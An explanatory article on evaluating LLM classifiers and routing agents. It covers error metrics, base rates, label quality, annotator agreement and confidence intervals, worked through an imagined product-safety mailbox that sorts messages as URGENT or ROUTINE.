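# Testing LLM Classifiers and Routing Agents Against Labelled Archives and Edge Cases

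## What does it mean for an LLM classifier to follow its criteria?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Organisations now use LLMs to sort items such as complaints, social-media posts, patients' messages and news reports. Someone writes the sorting rules in ordinary language and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the item to sort. The model returns one of a fixed set of labels. A model used this way is an LLM classifier, and the rules are its criteria. If the label determines which person, queue or tool handles the item next, the system is a routing agent.

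LLM classifiers are appealing because their rules are easy to change. An older kind of classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, never receives the policy behind the labels, so it has to be retrained to apply a new rule. Adding a rule to an LLM classifier only requires editing a paragraph, though its decisions may not follow the edited text.

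OpenAI runs such a classifier, Safety Reasoner, on its own products to check generated images and videos and block unsafe ones. In medicine, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three commercial LLMs would pick out the messages that pointed to a medical hazard from 2,000 patient text messages. Social scientists use LLMs for "coding", which means assigning texts to categories under a written codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used models to code news reports by what one political actor did to another.

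### From message to action

An imaginary company that sells household appliances receives 20,000 messages a month in its product safety mailbox. A message is URGENT if it reports an injury or fire that has happened and that the writer connects with the product. It is ROUTINE if the harm is only feared, hypothetical or part of a closed case. There are only two labels, so a request for a manual is also ROUTINE. Real organisations have similar plans. In an August 2026 strategy paper, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) list automated classification and routing of information among the agency's uses for AI, with the aim of finding product hazards faster.

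Suppose a customer writes, "The heater's cable melted last night and I burned my hand pulling out the plug." A series of steps, called the decision pipeline, leads from this message to a phone ringing in the safety department, and the LLM is only one of those steps.

Ordinary code receives the message and prepares it, and this preparation can change what the model classifies. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used 2,977 incident logs from UK police. It split long logs into segments of at most 400 words and had the model label each segment. If a mailbox did the same, the burned hand might be in one segment and the heater in another.

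The code then combines the message with the criteria. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends putting the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the content to classify in the user message. The prompt also specifies the form of the answer, such as exactly one character, 0 or 1.

The model answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Raising a setting called temperature gives lower-scoring tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score.

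An LLM classifier returns text, which other code has to turn into a label. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, asked for a label "with no other text" and in one printed example got the label followed by an explanation and a note. Their code took the first sequence that matched a valid label. Such repairs are common. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), 3,418 of the 36,998 predictions needed a retry or a clean-up. Some answers match no label, so the code needs a default. He et al. counted unreadable answers as errors on one of their datasets and assigned them to the class "Conflict" on the other. If a mailbox's code filed every unreadable answer under ROUTINE, some messages would get a label that didn't come from the model, and these could include messages about burned hands.

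Finally, the label triggers an action. URGENT alerts a safety officer, while ROUTINE puts the message in a queue for the week. The action can also be to refer the message to a person for a decision. A test that feeds messages to the model and compares its answers with the right ones tests only the classifier. It leaves out the other parts of the pipeline, which are the cutting, the reading of the answer and the action.

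### Counting the errors

Of the 20,000 messages, 200 are truly URGENT. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A confusion table sorts the month's decisions by what the message was and what the classifier made of it:

| | Classifier: URGENT | Classifier: ROUTINE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly URGENT | 190 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Truly ROUTINE | 396 (false positives) | 19,404 (true negatives) | 19,800 |
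| Total | 586 | 19,414 | 20,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. The two errors have different consequences, and misses are also harder to notice. The safety officer opens all 586 flagged messages and soon finds the 396 false alarms, but the 10 misses are among 19,414 unflagged messages, which are a low priority for review.

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flagged: 190 / 200 = 95%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved the flag: 190 / 586 = 32%. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

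F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.48 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a classifier cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing. F1 also treats precision and recall as equally important, which a safety department may not. Two alarms in three are false, and yet the officer reads about 20 messages a day in place of more than 600, and 190 of the 200 urgent ones are among them. Many departments would take that.

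Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. The classifier is right on 19,594 of 20,000 messages, or 98%, but a program that labelled every message ROUTINE would be right on 99%.

The same effect appears with real models in Basu and colleagues' set of 2,000 patient messages, 165 of which three physicians had judged to contain a hazard. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 13 messages, 3 of them correctly, and missed the other 162 hazards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 53 hazards and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49, each with about 240 to 250 false alarms. Gemini had the highest share of correct decisions, 91% against 82% for each of the others, but by far the lowest F1, 0.03 against 0.23 for GPT-5.5 and 0.22 for Claude. All three models had been instructed to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt.

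Behind these oddities stands the base rate, the share of incoming messages that truly belong to the class of interest. In the mailbox it is 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of ROUTINE messages that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* = 0.95, *f* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.01, the formula gives the 32% from above. If *b* rises to 0.10 and the classifier stays the same, precision rises to 84%. This matters when someone quotes a precision from a test set, because people who build test sets often fill them with interesting cases. Basu and colleagues also had a set of 41 scenarios written by physicians, in which 66% described a hazard, compared with 8% of the real messages. On a set with 66% hazards, the mailbox classifier would reach a precision of about 99% with the same *r* and *f*.

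### Accuracy, adherence and stability

"The classifier follows its criteria" can mean several things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Accuracy, in the broad sense, means that the decisions match the labels people consider correct. Everything in the confusion table measures accuracy. Adherence means that the decisions depend on the supplied criteria rather than on the names of the labels, habits from training or a few examples in the prompt. Stability means that the same input gets the same decision every time, and a change in that decision is called a flip.

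A classifier can be accurate without following its criteria. One that flagged every message with an angry tone and the word "burned" would agree with the labels much of the time without ever using the rule about closed cases. Halterman and Keith give an example from political science. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, while a coding scheme called CAMEO expressly excludes them. Because the word "protest" is so common in training data, a model may apply the general notion whichever codebook the prompt contains. The two codebooks agree on most news reports, so the model can still score well. Its errors would be on the rallies and all in the same direction, which is worse for a researcher than the same number of scattered mistakes.

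For the mailbox, the difference matters in practice when the company edits its criteria. Suppose it decides that a melted plug now counts as a fire. A classifier that had been matching the labels without following the criteria would carry on as before, and nobody could have predicted this from its excellent record. To find out beforehand, the company needs to test the classifier with altered criteria and check whether its decisions change to match.

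He and colleagues ran a test that separates the two properties. They reversed the order of the entries in a codebook without changing the definitions. On average across four models, 21.2% of the predictions changed, but accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. The test used 312 examples and small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no margin of error, so the 21% figure should not be assumed to hold for larger models. However, an accuracy score alone could not have revealed the problem in a model of any size.

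A classifier can also follow its criteria and still have low accuracy. If the clerks who labelled last year's messages used an older rule, a classifier that applied the current rule faithfully would lose points for it.

Stability, meaning that repeated runs give the same labels, is independent of both. The program that stamps ROUTINE on everything is perfectly stable. One model in the linguistic benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking, was less consistent, even though its median accuracy rose slightly, to 82.6%, as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. The benchmark measured agreement between runs separately from accuracy, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical labels and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa stayed at about 0.77 to 0.80, so the runs disagreed on a fair number of items throughout, including at temperature zero.

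An LLM's output can vary even at temperature zero, when nothing is drawn at random. Computers round the numbers they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch a request joins. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not help, because the variation does not come from random draws.

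A rounding difference can only change a decision that was nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. A classifier that answers with a single token should therefore rarely change its label, and mostly when the scores for URGENT and ROUTINE are nearly equal. Models that write their reasoning before the label are more likely to be affected, since one early token change can alter the rest of the text. Before applying their remedy, the researchers also had a model write solutions to school mathematics problems, and 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one token between the two ways of running it. Many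 of those differences were probably harmless, since a solution can be worded differently and reach the same answer.

The one good use of instability is to identify which segments to review. The police-log researchers classified each segment five times at a temperature of 0.7, reasoning that some randomness would change shaky decisions but not firm ones. A segment whose label never varies may still be wrong.

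### Why no test covers every input

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds two exceptions. A program with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them, and tests of any other program can at least rule out bugs on the inputs tested. Neither exception helps much here. Customers can write anything, and even if the company cut every message to 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^200 possible sequences. And where decisions can flip, a message that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday.

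Programmers can also establish that a program is correct by reasoning from its code. If a program contains the rule "injury reported and case not closed, therefore URGENT", someone can prove what it does with every combination of those two facts without running it. Nobody can do this from an LLM classifier's criteria, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusted long before the company wrote its rules. This is true even of a model trained specially for the job. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, which makes it more likely to match them on similar material but doesn't prove that it will apply a new policy correctly.

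Even if a proof technique for such models existed, it would need an exact statement of what to prove, and the criteria do not supply one. They leave open whether a scorch mark under a toaster is a fire, whether a man who writes that his cough began the week he bought the humidifier has connected the two, and what to do about a burn from a closed case that has since become infected. Careful people will disagree about such questions, as physicians do. In the study by Basu and colleagues, three physicians working separately reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a message contained a hazard, which is high but short of the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. OpenAI's guide advises policy writers to avoid words like "usually", to state which rule wins in a conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. This leaves fewer cases open to interpretation but does not eliminate them, because the new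 definitions also have to be interpreted. Sometimes the rules are missing. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers had to reconstruct codebooks from published articles because most of the studies they were repeating had never released the originals.

Stability is a partial exception to this. An operator who controls the servers can guarantee repeatable answers by installing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, though Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this can take up to twice as long to run. A customer of a hosted model usually has to rely on the provider's assurance that answers are repeatable. Adherence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns what the classifier would do with every message that might arrive, under criteria that nobody has written yet.

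The mailbox classifier makes 406 wrong decisions a month, so we can reject the claim that it is accurate on every input without using the argument. Any one of the ten missed injuries would have been enough to refute that claim.

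## Where do the correct labels come from, and how far can they be trusted?

To fill in the confusion table for the mailbox, someone had to know which 200 of the 20,000 messages were truly URGENT. A real company has only a labelled archive, a collection of past messages, each with the decision that people believe is correct. A classifier's score on the archive measures its agreement with those people. If they labelled a message wrongly, a classifier loses points for the correct answer and gains points for repeating their mistake.

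### Past decisions and present criteria

The easiest labels to get are the ones a company already has. For years clerks sorted the safety mailbox by hand, and the software stored which messages they passed to the safety officer. These historical labels record what the clerks did. To get criteria-based labels, someone rereads the old messages and decides what each label should be under the present criteria. The two can differ because the rule has changed, the clerk was tired, or she knew something that isn't in the message, such as what the customer had said on the phone.

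Testing against historical labels measures how closely the classifier matches the clerks' decisions. Suppose the clerks had grown used to complaints about one old toaster and filed nearly all of them as ROUTINE, including those that reported burns. A classifier that applied the criteria and flagged these burn complaints would be marked wrong each time, with a false positive, while one that ignored them would agree with the archive.

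An LLM that receives only the written criteria cannot pick up the toaster habit. It can pick it up if the company adds past decisions to the prompt as examples, or fine-tunes the model by training it further on those decisions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined fine-tuning with two small models and three political-science datasets. They attached the definitions in each codebook to the wrong label names, so that an answer could follow either the supplied definitions or the dataset's original labelling, but not both. Fine-tuning on the human labels raised the share of answers that followed the original labelling in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share that followed the supplied definitions rose reliably in only one of the six, by 2 points.

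RVL-CDIP is a well-known collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, labelled with 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. Researchers have compared document classifiers on it since 2015, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote some, went through all 400,000 pages and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% of the resumes to 31.3% of the letters. If the test pages have a similar error rate, a classifier that disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of pages must repeat the wrong label on at least about 9% of them.

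The labels counted as wrong here were judged by later definitions, some of which were matters of convention. Pictures of cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. Some of the 10.5% may therefore be old choices that nobody wrote down, but without written criteria, nobody can distinguish those choices from mistakes.

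Historical labels are also unreliable or missing for messages that nobody read carefully. A message that a clerk filed after glancing at the subject line has the same ROUTINE label as one she read twice, and a message that the spam filter deleted has no label. If the only messages labelled URGENT in the archive are the ones the clerks caught, the classifier's measured recall covers only injuries that a busy person would notice.

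Astronomers who keep lists of the papers based on each telescope's data have the same difficulty. *amc* (2025) describes an LLM system for this work and contrasts the large archive, where one person read each paper, with a "golden sample" of about 100 examples that reviewers labelled by consensus. Reviewers can also use the golden sample to measure the human readers' error rate, which people often assume is zero. The LLM can also recheck the papers that earlier readers rejected and flag those they may have missed.

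### Building the archive

A year of the mailbox holds 240,000 messages, of which the clerks marked, say, 2,000 URGENT. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain only about 20 urgent ones. The company can instead draw 500 from the clerks' URGENT pile and 1,500 from the 238,000 in the ROUTINE pile, and record how many messages each one stands for (4 in the urgent pile, about 159 in the routine one). Annotators then read all 2,000. If they find three injuries among the 1,500 ROUTINE messages, that suggests about 480 missed injuries in the year. With only three found, the true figure could easily be half or double that, but a count based on the clerks' labels alone would be zero. The company also needs the weights to compute precision, because about a quarter of the sampled messages are urgent, compared with 1% of the incoming mail.

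Archives also contain duplicates, because customers resend a complaint when nobody answers and their replies quote the whole earlier exchange. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had an identical or nearly identical page in the training set, so a model could get them right from memory. Even if a company never trains its LLM classifier on the archive, the person who rewrites the prompt learns from the messages she reads. A near-copy of one of those messages in the final test only shows whether she fixed a complaint she had already seen. The company should keep one copy and record the number of repeats, since repeats also arrive in real use and take up the safety officer's time.

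Personal data is hard to remove from an archive. Larson and Leach found Social Security numbers, birth dates, home addresses and similar data on 4.0% of the pages. Of the four automatic detectors they tried, the best caught 97% of the documents with a Social Security number and the worst caught 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of data on their list. The team marked the pages by hand instead and replaced most of the data with invented values of the same form. Neither the invented values nor plain black boxes changed any of a classifier's decisions on 445 resumes. In a safety mailbox, health details are personal data, but they are also what makes a message URGENT. The company can replace names and addresses with invented ones, but it has to keep details such as a burned hand, so it must still restrict who can read the archive.

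The company then divides the archive into improvement cases (the development set), which it may study while rewriting the prompt, and final test cases (the held-out set), which nobody who works on the prompt sees. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) used 573 news reports to find faults in a codebook on political violence and another 1,045 to check the revised wording, without letting the results on the 1,045 influence the revisions. If someone looks at the final test, fixes the prompt and tests again on the same messages, those messages become improvement cases.

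The dividing line should be a date, for example with messages from January to September used to improve the prompt and those from October to December kept for the final test. Suppose a heater's cable starts melting in March and 300 customers write about it within weeks. No two messages are copies, but they share the product, the fault and half the vocabulary. A random split puts some on each side, so the prompt's score partly reflects how well it handles messages much like those its author has studied. A split by date tests the prompt on later messages, including some about products that nobody owned in March, which is closer to the classifier's real job. The drawback is that a test from October to December contains many messages about heaters and few about fans. All correspondence about one case belongs on the same side, even when it runs across the date.

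### Two annotators

People who apply the present criteria also make mistakes, so two annotators label each message. Neither sees the other's answers, the clerk's old decision or the classifier's output, since any of these could sway them. Suppose they label 1,000 messages:

| | Annotator B: URGENT | Annotator B: ROUTINE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: URGENT | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Annotator A: ROUTINE | 15 | 950 | 965 |
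| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 messages, or 97%. Most of that agreement would arise even if neither had read anything. Each marks 3.5% of the messages URGENT. If they handed out those labels at random, both would choose URGENT on 0.035 × 0.035 = 0.1% of the messages and ROUTINE on 0.965 × 0.965 = 93.1%, which makes 93.2% in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually filled:

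kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.56.

If each annotator had marked half of the messages URGENT, the same 97% would have given a kappa of 0.94. The low value reflects disagreement over which messages are urgent. At least one annotator marked 50 messages URGENT, but both annotators marked only 20 of those. Depending on how the company settles the other 30, the archive contains between 20 and 50 urgent messages, and the classifier's recall changes accordingly.

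Settling such disputes is called adjudication. For *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of the errors LLMs make when they repair software, two annotators discussed their disagreements in person with two colleagues until they agreed. Before those discussions, the same two annotators had a kappa of 0.82 on one type of error and 0.49 on another. A low kappa is therefore not always the annotators' fault, since some questions are harder to answer consistently.

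A high kappa doesn't make the labels right either, since two people with the same misleading briefing will agree. Agreement can also depend on more than the written instructions. Tai and Li cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of coders. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The training sessions had probably supplied rules that the codebook left out, and an LLM classifier given only the codebook would lack them too.

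### What disagreement reveals about the criteria

When a model and a label disagree, Tai and Li have a reviewer read five to ten examples of the pattern and choose between four explanations. The model may have broken a clear rule. The label may break the rule, or similar texts may have different labels. The rule may be vague or contradictory in a way that better wording would fix. Or the rule may not cover the case, so someone has to make a new decision. Tai and Li found near-identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants, some labelled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants, so a classifier could match both only by luck.

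They also found a fault in the codebook's wording. It defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but a note beneath the definition accepted any case in which "a body is found with bullet wounds". They rewrote that note and the entry for the catch-all class "Other", and the F1 for "Other" on the held-out reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They point out that the higher score means the model now reproduces the labels better, but doesn't prove that the new rule is correct.

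Annotators sometimes fill a gap in their instructions with their own convention. In the protest data, Halterman and Keith noticed that a march near its target could count as a march or as a protest. The annotators seemed to prefer "march", though the codebook has no explicit rule for this case. If 12 of the 30 disputed messages in the mailbox were about smoke without flames, adding a sentence about smoke to the criteria would help more than telling the annotators to concentrate.

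An experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* partly supports this. Crowd workers coded the same 20 texts with either the original codebook or a clearer one. Workers using the clearer one were more consistent with one another, and the chance that two randomly drawn answers to the same text would differ fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the researchers' own coders rose from 60% to 66%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.167), so the evidence that the clearer codebook also made them more accurate is weak.

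Some gaps in grading criteria appear only once people start judging real cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the output of an LLM that picked out names in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but they discovered what those criteria were through the grading itself. The paper calls this criteria drift. Participants added rules when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the rules they already had. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they accepted output in which most items were. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One gave bad grades he no longer believed in to stay consistent with his earlier ones.

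*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same among 12 practitioners who refined an LLM's scores for tasks such as triaging patients and screening job applicants. Both groups were small and worked for less than two hours on tasks they hadn't chosen, so neither study shows how much an experienced safety department's criteria would change.

Drift can improve the criteria, for example when an annotator realises that nobody thought of smoke. But annotators should not see the classifier's answers, because they might relax "all" to "most" when the classifier fails to meet "all". The company should let the criteria change while people label the improvement cases, then settle the wording and review the early labels before anyone labels the final test. If the criteria change after that, the affected messages need new labels.

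### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, that the classifier is right on 97% of the messages, and that the two kinds of error are independent. With two classes, the classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923.

The measured accuracy is 92.3%, but a perfect classifier would get only 95%. In nearly two-thirds of the apparent errors, the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

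We often can't expect a classifier's errors to be independent of the clerks' errors. A classifier that made exactly the same mistakes as the clerks, who mislabelled 5% of the messages, would score 100%. It would appear to beat the first classifier by almost 8 points, although it would be 2 points less accurate.

The damage is far greater for a rare class. If 5% of all labels in the 20,000-message mailbox were wrong at random, 190 of the 200 urgent messages would still be labelled URGENT, and so would 990 routine ones. A perfect classifier would flag only the 200 urgent messages, and the 990 would count as misses, giving a measured recall of 190 / 1,180 = 16%. Real annotators' errors aren't spread so evenly, but an overall error rate that sounds tolerable can still make the figures for URGENT worthless.

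Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten popular datasets were wrong, with rates between 1.1% and 3.9% in the three text datasets. They used a program to flag suspicious labels and had five crowd workers review each one, or a sample where there were too many. Correcting the labels did not change which models scored highest. However, larger models had reproduced more of the systematic mistakes. On ImageNet, a set of photographs, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled test items had been modestly higher.

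Halterman and Keith reread a model's answers alongside the official labels in their three political-science datasets. They judged the label wrong in 1 of 24 texts (4%), 5 of 50 (10%) and 5 of 62 (8%). Their samples included answers that had been counted as correct. This matters because a company that rechecks only the messages on which its classifier and the archive disagree will find wrong labels that lowered the classifier's score but miss those that raised it, so its corrections can only raise the score.

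A random check avoids this and need not be large. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) studied a corpus of about 300,000 labelled words, 1.2% of them mislabelled. Two sampling methods needed medians of 281 and 293 checks to estimate the error rate to the precision the researchers had set. In the mailbox, though, 281 random messages would include about three urgent ones, so the messages labelled URGENT need a separate check.

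Cleaning up wrong labels changes measured accuracy more on some tests than on others. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of 8,552 test pairs of chatbot replies, each labelled with the reply a person preferred. Removing 191 pairs whose labels another model had judged wrong raised the tested model's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.2%.

### Labels from an LLM

Labelling 2,000 messages twice takes people weeks, but an LLM can do it well in an afternoon. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, had two models from competing companies sort the instructions that a programmer had given to an AI coding assistant. Over several rounds, a person looked for patterns in the models' disagreements and clarified the codebook. On 512 instructions not used in those rounds, the two models reached a kappa of 0.81. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also uses disagreement between models to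 find ambiguous definitions, but an expert then answers questions about the contested cases, and only the expert's answers may become rules. Keeping a person involved limits how much work an LLM can save. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs could replace 9% to 33% of the annotation work in software engineering without significantly changing the agreement between annotators, as long as the model's confidence decided which items it handled.

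LLMs can also help to find wrong labels, with mixed success. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items in tests of LLMs. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), LLM agents flagged 279 of 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations. Physicians reviewed seven of these and agreed with the agents every time.

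*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a much lower yield in tests of cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An automated check then confirmed a wrong label for 24% of the flags it examined, but for 65% the official answer was right and the models had all made the same mistake.

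Shared mistakes like these are the main argument against letting LLMs produce the final labels. If the labelling model and the classifier both overlook burns in closed cases, the test shows perfect agreement, and a person who reads only the disagreements will never see the mislabelled messages. Using two different models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The kappa of 0.81 in Leith's study measures agreement between two models, so it doesn't show how often a person would have agreed with either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how LLM evaluation goes wrong, warns that models that judge other models can become consistent with one another while drifting from human judgment.

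For the mailbox, an LLM can reasonably label the improvement cases and look for missed injuries in the ROUTINE pile, while people label the final test. If that is too much work, people can label a random sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes methods that use a small sample of human labels to correct totals computed from LLM labels, such as the number of injuries in a year. These methods don't depend on assumptions about how the LLM errs, but they do require that the messages people label are chosen at random rather than because they look interesting.

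An LLM labeller may also change without notice when its provider updates it, and the classifier will then seem to have improved or declined. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the LLM periodically judge the same fixed set of human-labelled items. A shift in its answers shows that the labeller has changed.

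## How much does a good score on the archive prove?

So far we have assumed that the mailbox classifier's recall is exactly 95%, but a real company never learns the exact figure. It runs the classifier on the URGENT messages in its final test set, perhaps 300 of them, and counts how many the classifier catches. If it catches 285, the score is 95%, though with a different 300 messages it might have caught 281 or 290. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on that population.

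### The interval around 95%

The usual way to express the uncertainty starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a share *p* of *n* cases,

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is 1.26 percentage points for 285 of 300. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 92.5% to 97.5%. Miller recommends this method, which relies on the test having many questions. On small tests it breaks down, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

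They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. Wilson's method goes through the possible true values and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that belongs to that value rather than to the score. With *z* = 1.96, this works out as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 285 of 300, the interval is (0.9564 ± 0.0255) / 1.0128, or about 91.9% to 96.9%. With 200 urgent messages a month, the company should expect to miss between 6 and 16 of them. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases, or 1,200 urgent messages, which would take six months to arrive.

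After simulating many alternatives, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the test's own items to measure how much the score varies, gave intervals that were too narrow in almost every case. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

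A perfect score also leaves room for errors. A classifier that misses 1% of urgent messages has a chance of 0.99^300, or about 5%, of catching all 300 in a test. More generally, a classifier with miss rate *m* has a chance of (1 − *m*)^*n* of catching all *n* messages. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To support a claim that the classifier misses fewer than one urgent message in a thousand, the company would need 3,000 URGENT cases without a miss, which would take 15 months to arrive.

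All these calculations account only for chance in which messages were picked for the final test. They assume that the labels are right and that future mail will resemble the test messages. The second assumption may not hold in June if the test messages date from October to December.

### Finding enough urgent messages

At a base rate of 1%, a random sample needs about 30,000 messages to contain 300 URGENT ones. At a minute per message, each of the two annotators would spend 500 hours on them, nearly all of it on messages that aren't urgent. The company avoided this when it built its archive by drawing separately from the clerks' two piles and taking a much larger share of the URGENT one. This is called stratified sampling, and the piles are the strata.

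The company must then weight each case by the number of real messages it represents. Suppose it has 500 URGENT and 500 ROUTINE cases and forgets the weights. The classifier catches 475 of the URGENT cases and wrongly flags 10 of the ROUTINE ones, so its precision appears to be 475 / 485 = 97.9%, when in use it is 32%. With 200 urgent and 19,800 routine messages a month, each URGENT case represents 0.4 messages and each ROUTINE case represents 39.6. The weighted counts are 475 × 0.4 = 190 true alarms and 10 × 39.6 = 396 false ones, which give the correct precision of 190 / 586 = 32%. Recall doesn't need weighting here, because it involves only the URGENT cases, which all have the same weight.

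However, the corrected precision depends on only ten wrongly flagged messages. The Wilson interval for 10 of 500 runs from 1.1% to 3.6%, or about 216 to 721 false alarms a month. Even if the recall is exactly 95%, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 47%. A company that cares about the safety officer's workload should label more ROUTINE cases.

A real test set has the same property. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a classifier that stops programmers from sending passwords and confidential material to AI coding assistants. Of the 927 prompts in the main test, 368 contained something to stop. The classifier caught 355 of these and wrongly stopped 17 of the other 559, so its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 95%. If only one real prompt in a hundred contained anything sensitive, the same error rates would give a precision of 24%. The paper sensibly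 reports recall and the false-positive rate rather than precision, since a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect either.

False alarms are a common weakness of classifiers that read policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that safety models designed to accept a platform's own policy had high recall but tended to flag harmless posts. A test set full of violations understates this problem because it contains few harmless posts to flag.

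Recall is harder to measure when the company doesn't already know which messages are urgent. Suppose it runs the classifier on a month of old mail and divides the messages into two strata, flagged and unflagged. Reading all 586 flagged messages gives the precision. The misses are among the 19,414 unflagged messages, and a sample of 1,500 of those would contain fewer than one on average. If the annotators find none, there could still be 39 missed injuries (0.2% of the unflagged messages, by the rule of three), and recall could be as low as 83%. They would find more misses by concentrating on unflagged messages that mention burns or smoke, but that would leave fewer labels for the remaining messages, where any injury described in unexpected words would be.

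### When 300 messages count as 60

The formulas assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 300 URGENT cases are 60 complaints, each appearing in five nearly identical versions, and the classifier always gives all five the same label. The company then has only 60 pieces of evidence. A score of 57 out of 60 is still 95%, but its Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%, more than twice as wide as before.

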